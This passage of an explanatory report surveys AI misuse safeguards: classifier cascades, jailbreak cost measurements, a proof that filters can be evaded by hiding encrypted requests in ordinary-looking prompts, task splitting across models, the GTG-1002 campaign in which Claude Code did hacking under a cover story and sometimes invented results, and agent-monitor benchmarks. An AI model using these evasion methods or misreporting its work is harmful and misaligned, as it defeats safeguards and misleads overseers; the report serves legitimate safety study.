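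In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange, and a separate classifier also checks those with a high probe score. The decision then gives the two scores about equal weight. In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges sent to the classifier were flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

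The table gives results for the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got adequate answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
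| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer design certainly costs less to run, but the fall in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's figure of 87 per cent suggests. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38-point increase reported in the 2025 paper. In the table, the older design's rate is 0.073 per cent, which makes the drop about a third.

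The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would be expected to reveal three or four serious weaknesses, but would still reveal one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had eight, compared with an expected 18 or 19 at the old rate, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference. The comparison is imperfect because the designs guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

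Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Later versions and other developers

Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a weaker model, so it performed only about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hostile user whom the classifier catches therefore reaches a less capable model with its own safeguards. This protection weakens as the substitute improves. At launch, Fable 5 sent flagged biology questions to Opus 4.8, but it now sends them to the stronger Opus 5.

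According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A hostile user therefore can't avoid them by moving the incriminating part of a request into an attachment. An innocent user can also trigger them with a document someone else wrote. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, but only in the categories where false positives are rarest.

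Fable 5's biology classifier shows how the written rules work in practice. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of very probably harmless requests. It then rewrote the constitution with advice from outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. This accounts for the 85 per cent fall in biology requests sent to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, so most of the earlier interventions were probably avoidable. Confirming this would require knowing how many harmful requests each version missed, which Anthropic did not publish.

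The security company NeuralTrust reports that Opus 5 uses the same arrangement of probe and classifier for hacking requests. The classifiers let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, because programmers defending their own software normally have the source. They block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more computation examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak. Screening by subject is simpler, but it sends all harmless biology questions, including students' homework, to the second stage, and it misses harmful requests that are successfully disguised as another subject. Other developers use general-purpose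 models with written instructions as classifiers, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia offer ready-made filters to companies that build products on AI models.

### A mathematical limit on weak filters

Classifiers are practical because they need much less computing than the models they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can let harmful prompts past a classifier, however it is trained. Their main theorem applies to prompt filters that run much faster than the model and cannot inspect its internals. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers.

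One such puzzle asks for the value of

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which is the remainder after dividing *r* to the power 2^*t* by *n*. Here *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes must square *r* again and again, *t* times in a row. The person who chose the primes can use them to shorten the exponent first. If *t* is a billion and *n* has 2,048 binary digits, the solver needs a billion squarings and the setter only a few thousand multiplications.

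In the proof, a hostile user encrypts a harmful request, with the solution to a puzzle as the key. He then uses a language model to write an ordinary-looking prompt that hides the puzzle and the encrypted request. Language models choose words partly at random, and he replaces the random choices with his hidden message, which looks equally random. The target model has time to recover the message, solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't tell the prompt from an innocent one without the solution.

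Ball and colleagues prove a related limit on filters that read answers. It holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model, but only if the harm in an answer is very hard to work out, as it might be in a complicated business plan. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them have similar limits.

The theorem proves only that some model exists for which filtering fails, which doesn't rule out filters being useful in practice. The researchers constructed that model to decode hidden messages, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason not to claim that a filter is unbeatable. Still, much simpler disguises cut Claude's science score by a third or more,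 so a real model would probably do badly at anything resembling the procedure in the proof.

A proof that no filter is perfect does not rule out a classifier that stops 95 per cent of the attacks people actually try, and each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the user.

Probes are an exception to the main theorem, which covers only filters without access to the model's internal activity. The hidden request gets past the filter because decoding it takes more computation than the filter has. A probe reads the results of that computation from inside the model. Nobody has proved that a probe would recognise a decoded request, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety.

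### What the strongest classifiers cover

Anthropic tested both generations of Constitutional Classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 now blocks or redirects requests involving offensive hacking, dual-use biology, some work on building advanced AI models, and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Fable's list of subjects is much the same. The Frontier Model Forum's report on the wider industry also concentrates on catastrophic harms.

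None of these lists includes battlefield tactics, supply lines or weapon repairs, which make up much of what former Boko Haram members said they had asked about. Some classifiers may still check for these topics, and providers search for violent extremism in other ways. But a fighter asking about a jammed rifle probably faces only the model's refusal training and any later review.

One reason is that developers match their strongest safeguards to what a model newly makes possible. For example, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 lighter hacking safeguards than Mythos 5 because it was much less capable at hacking. Advice on cleaning a rifle doesn't become a catastrophic danger when models improve, because people can already get it from manuals and experienced soldiers.

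A constitution for logistics is also hard to write because it would have to forbid something like moving fuel and food for forty people over bad roads, which aid agencies do every week. A constitution for chemical weapons can name restricted chemicals and the steps for making them. Anthropic could block nearly all biology questions on Fable 5 for a time because most of its customers never ask any, but it could not do the same with questions about vehicles, radios or planning a journey.

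Explosives and explicit attack planning are easier to describe, and developers could cover them with existing methods. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research on a classifier for bomb-making questions alone. The obstacle is how developers set their priorities, so the complaint that laboratories have neglected conventional weapons applies directly here.

Tactical questions would be hard to catch even if a company wanted its classifiers to cover them. A classifier that reads the whole exchange would probably miss Boko Haram's question about jumping trenches on motorcycles if the user didn't mention the army base.

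## What it costs to break the safeguards and how serious a break is

Skilled testers who attack a model's safeguards for long enough nearly always get through. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some systems took minutes to break and others most of a working day, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Testers therefore now tend to report how much time or money it took to find a universal jailbreak. A developer can compare that figure with what a particular kind of hostile user can spend.

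### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI's staff pose as attackers. They count a universal jailbreak as strong if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. A jailbreak that relies on a disguise doesn't count as strong if the disguise garbles the model's answers.

Experts tried to get two models, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. They broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes and the later model's in just over seven hours, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

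The two times measure somewhat different work. The expert who broke the earlier model in 10 minutes used a method that was already public, so that figure excludes the time spent inventing it, whereas the experts had to develop a new method for the later model. Some of the increase may therefore come from the developer blocking published methods. Blocking them is still useful because most hostile users can't invent their own, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. But for a group of 30 that shares its methods, seven hours of work averages 14 minutes per member.

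In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about these results, AISI's Xander Davies called the time taken to break a model a "pretty rough metric" (Davies, 2025). It depends on who is attacking and what they have learned from earlier models. He also said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their defences. A team whose skills had stayed the same would probably have seen an even larger increase in time between the two models, and today's team could probably break the later one in under seven hours.

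The time it takes to break safeguards on biological misuse is a poor guide to the time needed for other subjects. AISI's experts needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to break the same model's safeguards on other harmful subjects. Times also differed between providers, ranging from half an hour to five hours for recent models. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. AISI says safeguards are uneven because developers build some classifiers for a single kind of misuse, and because a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying customers. Most of what former Boko Haram members described asking about is probably covered by the safeguards that take about 10 minutes to break.

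More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a competition to attack AI agents, and AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The correlation was weakly positive, at about 0.3 (R² = 0.097), so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI points out that a more capable model can also be easier to attack, for example if it handles a language that the classifier monitoring it does not. The competition involved agents, so the exact figure may not apply to questions about biology. Davies attributes the large gains mainly to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, and the 40-fold change in six months is hard to explain any other way.

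That investment seems to have reached computer security in 2026. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and nobody outside the company has published how long the replacement would take to break.

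### Attacks that learn from each refusal

In a fixed attack, the attacker sends a prepared list of prompts regardless of how the model replies. An attacker can instead use each reply to decide what to try next, for example by rewording a request the model refused, which makes the attack adaptive.

A combination lock shows how much feedback can help an attacker. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, so a thief who tries 1,000 chosen in advance has a one in 1,000 chance of opening it. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit, he can set one dial at a time and needs at most 60 attempts. A model's refusals give much vaguer feedback than a click, but even vague feedback can save an attacker many attempts. The automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 is adaptive in this way.

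Fixed attacks are still useful to testers. They cost less, and sending the same ones to every model makes the results comparable. They also show whether a developer has repaired a known weakness. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new rounds with automated attackers. Testing with the old jailbreaks alone could have shown whether OpenAI had fixed those weaknesses, but not whether there were others.

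### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four companies' flagship models using only fixed attacks. The researchers started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, that change how a request is framed, how its text is presented or what surrounds it in the conversation. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

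The attacks had to obtain answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half the requests were technical and had little or no legitimate use. The others were simpler but plainly stated a harmful aim. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one domain.

Testing every attack on every request would have taken about 2.2 million conversations (1,500 × 360 × 4), so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped any that failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and ran those that succeeded on at least half against the full set. This screening loses few real jailbreaks, since one that works 75 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of failing the first round.

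| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cheapest universal jailbreak was in the cyber domain, where one for Grok 4.5 cost about $24. Skill made a large difference. More than three-quarters of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, so someone with his experience would usually succeed on the first or second attempt. The expert-built and random attacks did best in much the same domains of the five tested. The red-teamer was mostly making better use of weaknesses that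 the random search had also found, so a developer could find them cheaply.

Newer models were not consistently harder to break. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, compared with ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.5 had more overall in the random search. This fits AISI's finding that safeguards improve when a company works on them, not simply because a model is newer or more capable.

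Explosives are the domain that matters most for groups like Boko Haram, and neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had a universal jailbreak in that domain. This is some evidence that the best-defended models' safeguards cover conventional weapons. However, the experts who reviewed the technical requests disagreed more about how harmful the requests were for explosives than for most other domains.

A group that can choose its model will use the one whose safeguards are easiest to break. Boko Haram's units already compared answers from different chatbots, and a refusal from Claude matters little to them if Grok will give an equally good answer. Strong safeguards on a single model therefore mainly prevent misuse of abilities that its competitors lack. How much misuse they prevent depends on the quality of the answers, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the information they extracted was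 accurate or how much it would help someone.

### Why a clean result is not proof of security

The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower limit for one search method. If each attack costs *c* dollars to test and a share *p* of them work, an attacker should expect to spend about *c*/*p* to find one that works. When no attack has worked, a tester can only estimate an upper limit for *p*. After 1,000 random failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in every 1,000 attacks would work, because 0.997<sup>1,000</sup> is about 0.05. But three in every 1,000 of FAR.AI's 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the random search does not rule out about that many working jailbreaks in the pool.

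The bar for a universal jailbreak was also stricter than the stated 75 per cent. Automated graders decided whether each attack had worked, and a comparison with 600 human judgements showed that they missed about 24 per cent of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to be credited with 75 per cent. In biology the graders missed about a third of successes, so even a perfect attack would usually have fallen short if the misses were spread evenly. They must have been somewhat uneven, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass the bar in biology. Even so, a score of zero doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work on many requests in a domain.

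Most importantly, FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues explain that searching afresh against each live model would have cost too much across so many requests, but acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The omission could matter a lot for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, although AISI's experts had earlier developed one for its hacking safeguards in six hours. OpenAI changed those safeguards between the two tests, so the fixes might explain the difference. Still, AISI's result is a strong reason not to read FAR.AI's zeros as a sign that the models are secure.

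FAR.AI draws a narrower conclusion from the same attacks, which it uses to define a "Minimal Standard". A model fails if common, publicly known methods reliably get dangerous help from it. Failing is informative because other developers already run defences that stop these methods. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to less obvious attacks.

Several results published since July concern persistent attackers. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of 17 benchmarks, which it funds itself and keeps separate from its private work for AI companies. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, its results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with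 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's training, so the figures probably exclude the classifiers around it. If so, those classifiers contributed substantially to GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result in July.

### The restriction on Fable 5

Hours and dollars measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how much damage it could do. In June 2026 a dispute over the damage from one jailbreak took a leading model off the market for almost three weeks.

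Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. In the weeks before, the US government, AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. If so, Fable 5 was an exception to AISI's record of breaking everything it tested.

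On 12 June the government used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it closed both models to everyone. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

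The concern came partly from Amazon. The Hacker News (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide forbidden information that could help with cyberattacks. According to the same report, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, wrote that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

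Sacks's charge is the best argument for the restriction. If a credible tester shows a developer a weakness and the developer declines to fix it, the government may have no other quick way to force a fix. A suspension can also be lifted, as this one was on 1 July, whereas the damage from a serious cyberattack often can't be undone. Officials may also have had information they could not publish.

Anthropic called the finding "a narrow potential jailbreak" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*) and objected that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. AISI's results support the second point. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so all of them would have qualified for a recall if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify it.

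Anthropic also argued that models already on the market could do the same things. Security Affairs reports that the company named GPT-5.5, which remained available without any export restriction. If so, attackers would have lost little from the suspension, while the security teams that had built Fable 5 into their work had to switch to something else. Several security leaders made a similar argument in a letter to the government, and some specialists in export law doubted the government's authority to act, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Nationality was also a crude test for hostility. If Anthropic had been able to apply it, a hospital's security team in Canada would have lost access while an American criminal kept it.

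Even if GPT-5.5 can reproduce the outputs in the report, the same technique might have got more out of Fable 5, which was the more capable model. Pre-launch testing makes it less likely that one technique would unlock everything, but the testers may never have tried this one. On the public evidence, withdrawing two models over a narrow jailbreak was out of proportion to the danger, and a deadline for fixing it would have addressed Sacks's complaint with much less disruption. That judgement relies heavily on Anthropic's account, because the government published so little of its own.

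When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its hacking classifiers should block. They block activities that mainly help attackers, such as creating ransomware. They also block professional work such as authorised penetration tests, at least until Anthropic has better ways to limit this work to people it trusts. They allow most defensive work, but Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, as it did in biology. This margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

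A person can therefore get past the classifiers without obtaining anything dangerous. If the answer was in the safety margin, Anthropic would have preferred to give it. Anthropic also tries to block Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but accepts it finding those they can.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outside researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to report it, even though companies can usually produce a fix once they know. Researchers can report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's hacking safeguards through a programme that Anthropic opened when it published its list, but the company and the researcher may still disagree about how serious a jailbreak is.

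### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Along with its list, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of hacking jailbreaks, with each level several times worse than the one below. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious if the model had found the flaw then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak.

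In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, published a draft *Jailbreak Rating Framework* that is very similar. It covers only cybersecurity, as Kumari, in *Explained*, notes. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

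- *Capability gain* is 0 if existing tools or models would serve the attacker just as well, and 3 if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards.
- *Capability scope* is 0 if the jailbreak works for one action or target only, and 3 if it works unchanged for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking.
- *Ease of deployment* is 0 if an expert has to guide the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can set off an automated attack with little effort.
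- *Ease of discovery* is 0 if finding the method takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

Capability gain and scope describe severity, and the two kinds of ease describe likelihood. The framework combines these scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating.

An invented case shows why the limit is needed. Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to point out an old flaw in one brand of office printer, which lets anyone on the same network make it print blank pages. Free scanners already find this flaw, the jailbreak is on a public forum, and a beginner can use it. Suppose a second jailbreak gets the model to find new flaws of this kind in many brands of printer, which no available tool can do. An expert has to guide it, and the researcher who discovered the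 jailbreak after months of costly work has told only the developer. The table scores both jailbreaks, then scores the second again after a leak. Scores of 1 and 2 are a matter of judgement.

| Score | Old flaw, public method | New flaws, secret method | New flaws, leaked method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 | 3 |
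| Simple total | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Simply adding up the scores would make the useless jailbreak look worse than the secret one that finds new printer flaws. The framework instead ranks the useless jailbreak lowest because its capability gain is 0, and the provider deals with it under its ordinary policies. The leak changes only how easy the second jailbreak is to discover, but makes it much more urgent to fix. If a free tool can find the same flaws next year, the second jailbreak's capability gain drops to 0 and fixing it is no longer urgent.

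The framework would have focused the Fable 5 dispute on capability gain. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, the gain was 0. The government would have had to name something that Fable 5 did better, and a third party could have tested it. But the framework does not specify who that third party should be, and a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding a low gain.

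The moving baseline also creates an awkward incentive. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak's gain is measured against alternatives that include other models with fewer safeguards. If an attacker can get the same help from Grok 4.5 after spending $58, a jailbreak of a better-defended model adds little and scores low. That score correctly measures what the one jailbreak adds, but if several companies have equally weak safeguards, each can point to the others and rate its own jailbreaks as harmless, while attackers get the help from any of them. A developer can use such a rating to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it can't show whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. FAR.AI's standard avoids the problem by testing each model against the same attacks, whatever its competitors allow.

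Extending the framework beyond hacking would be hard. A tester can run a scanner and a jailbroken model on the same program and compare their findings in an afternoon. Measuring how much a model's advice about a pathogen helps someone would require a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', and a trial in which volunteers build bombs would be unethical. For now, the scale does not cover jailbreaks that help an armed group with explosives.

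## Agents and harmful tasks split into harmless steps

A hostile user doesn't need a jailbreak if he can reach his goal through requests that the model is meant to grant. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT questions a hobbyist might ask, about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked how to build a bomb.

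Splitting a harmful task into harmless steps matters more when the model is an agent. A chatbot's user has to act on its advice, but an agent can send an email, run a program or place an order itself, then use the result to decide what to do next. It may take hundreds of steps before anyone reads any of them, and the user doesn't need the skill to carry them out. Sometimes the steps are harmful only in combination. Logging in to a server, listing its accounts and copying a database are all routine for an administrator, but together they may be a theft.

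### Why a check on each step fails

Suppose a task has eight steps, and a provider stops any user who is more than 10 per cent likely to be hostile. One user in 10,000 is hostile, and each step is three times as common in hostile users' work as in legitimate users'. If the provider checks each step separately, the estimated probability that the user is hostile rises from 0.01 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, so all eight steps pass.

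A check that keeps a record of the earlier steps can combine their evidence. If the steps are independent, the odds that the user is hostile are 3ⁿ to 10,000 after *n* steps. The probability is about 7 per cent after six steps and 18 per cent after seven, so this check stops the task at the seventh step.

By then the first six steps have had their effects. The steps are also rarely independent. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own network, may take all eight for the same reasons as an attacker. If legitimate users who take the first step usually take the rest, the later steps add hardly any evidence that the user is hostile. The sequence is then evidence of what the user is doing, but not of whether he has permission to do it.

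Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge a model's outputs by their meaning. Whether an output is permissible can even be undecidable, which means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. They also pointed out that a user can assemble a forbidden output from permitted ones. A filter that judges each output separately must then either block something that legitimate users need or let the hostile user achieve the harmful goal. More computing power would not help, because nothing is disguised, unlike in Ball and colleagues' proof, where a filter fails because it lacks the computing power to see through a disguise.

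A user can also divide the work between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that often comply. The capable model handled the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and the weaker one handled the easy but harmful parts. When the task was to write code with a deliberate security flaw, the largest gain came from pairing Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2. Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time, though neither managed much more than 3 per cent alone. Another weak model succeeded 25 per cent of the time by itself and only 31 per cent with its best partner. Since the capable model was never asked for anything harmful, training it to refuse more reliably would not have prevented this misuse.

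Newer models have the same weakness. Brown and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1 per cent of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split up each question and combined GPT-5's answers, the pair got about 51 per cent right, although guessing probably accounts for part of that. The gain depended on how well the weaker model did alone. Adding GPT-5 made no difference to Qwen3-235B, a strong open-weight model that answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly by itself.

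### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real campaign that combined task splitting with a cover story. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

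The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators' software, not Claude, tracked the whole attack and combined the results.

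Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords and selecting which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

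Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the activity because of its length and intensity. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and alerted victims and the authorities. Monitoring therefore detected an operation that Claude's refusal training had failed to stop, though too late for some victims. Anthropic did not publish how long the group had been active before it was detected, so outsiders can't judge how quickly the monitoring worked.

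Some outside security researchers doubted that the attack had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, and complained about the lack of technical evidence. The report names no victims and lists no network addresses or code samples that other defenders could compare with their own records. It also gives no evidence for attributing the attack to China and doesn't explain how Anthropic counted tactical work, though a scan of 1,000 computers could count as one action or 1,000.

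Anthropic's own account includes reasons for caution. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. They also relied mainly on freely available hacking tools, which already automate much of the work. Anthropic's central claim, that the group used Claude for a large part of real break-ins, is credible because Anthropic could read the conversations. The percentage and the attribution are harder to accept without evidence others can examine.

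### How often agents refuse

GTG-1002 gave Claude an innocent explanation for its tasks. Most benchmarks of harmful agent tasks use openly harmful requests, which are easier to recognise. *AgentHarm* (2024), an influential early example, has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and cybercrime. Each task requires the agent to use two to eight tools, which are simulated so that its actions have no real effects. The score reflects how well the agent carries out the task, because an agent that agrees to commit fraud but does it badly is less useful to a criminal.

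GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, refused 49 per cent of these tasks and completed about half of them without a jailbreak, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

Refusal rates can now be much higher, but they can also mislead. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) recorded refusals on 89.2 per cent of 176 AgentHarm requests before any attack, yet the agents still met 25.6 per cent of the criteria for completing them. Even if the agents fully completed every request they didn't refuse, those requests would account for only 10.8 of the 25.6 points. The other 14.8 points must come from tasks that the agents refused at some stage, so the agents met, on average, at least about a sixth of the criteria for those tasks (14.8 ÷ 89.2). Some of that may have been harmless preparation, such as looking up a name, but an agent that refuses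 partway through a task can't necessarily undo the steps it has already taken.

Agents that operate a phone by reading the screen and tapping did worse in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026). Several open-weight agents, including AutoGLM-Phone and UI-TARS, refused none of the misuse tasks, and the much larger Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2 per cent of them at the first step. Commercial agents recognised some openly malicious tasks, such as threatening someone, but apart from GPT-5.4 they rarely reacted when an ordinary-looking action had a harmful purpose. An agent that misses a hidden purpose in a single task is unlikely to notice one that the user has spread over several tasks.

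Comparing agents with chatbots requires a careful definition of refusal. If someone asks a chatbot to send a threatening email, it may reply that it can't send email. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) does not count this as a refusal, because the chatbot cited the missing tool rather than the threat. Counting it would exaggerate how much safer a model is without tools.

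### Monitors that read the whole sequence

A provider can have a second model, called a monitor, read the agent's work as it happens and stop the agent if necessary. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested such monitors on 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task consisted of three to 13 innocent-looking requests. The researchers allowed the monitors to flag up to 10 per cent of the harmless tasks by mistake.

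They also checked when each monitor first raised a flag. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the user's goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25, collects the passwords that victims send back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 would be too late.

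| What the monitor judges | Harmful tasks flagged | Harmful tasks flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Every message, with the conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has picked out | 93% | 50% |

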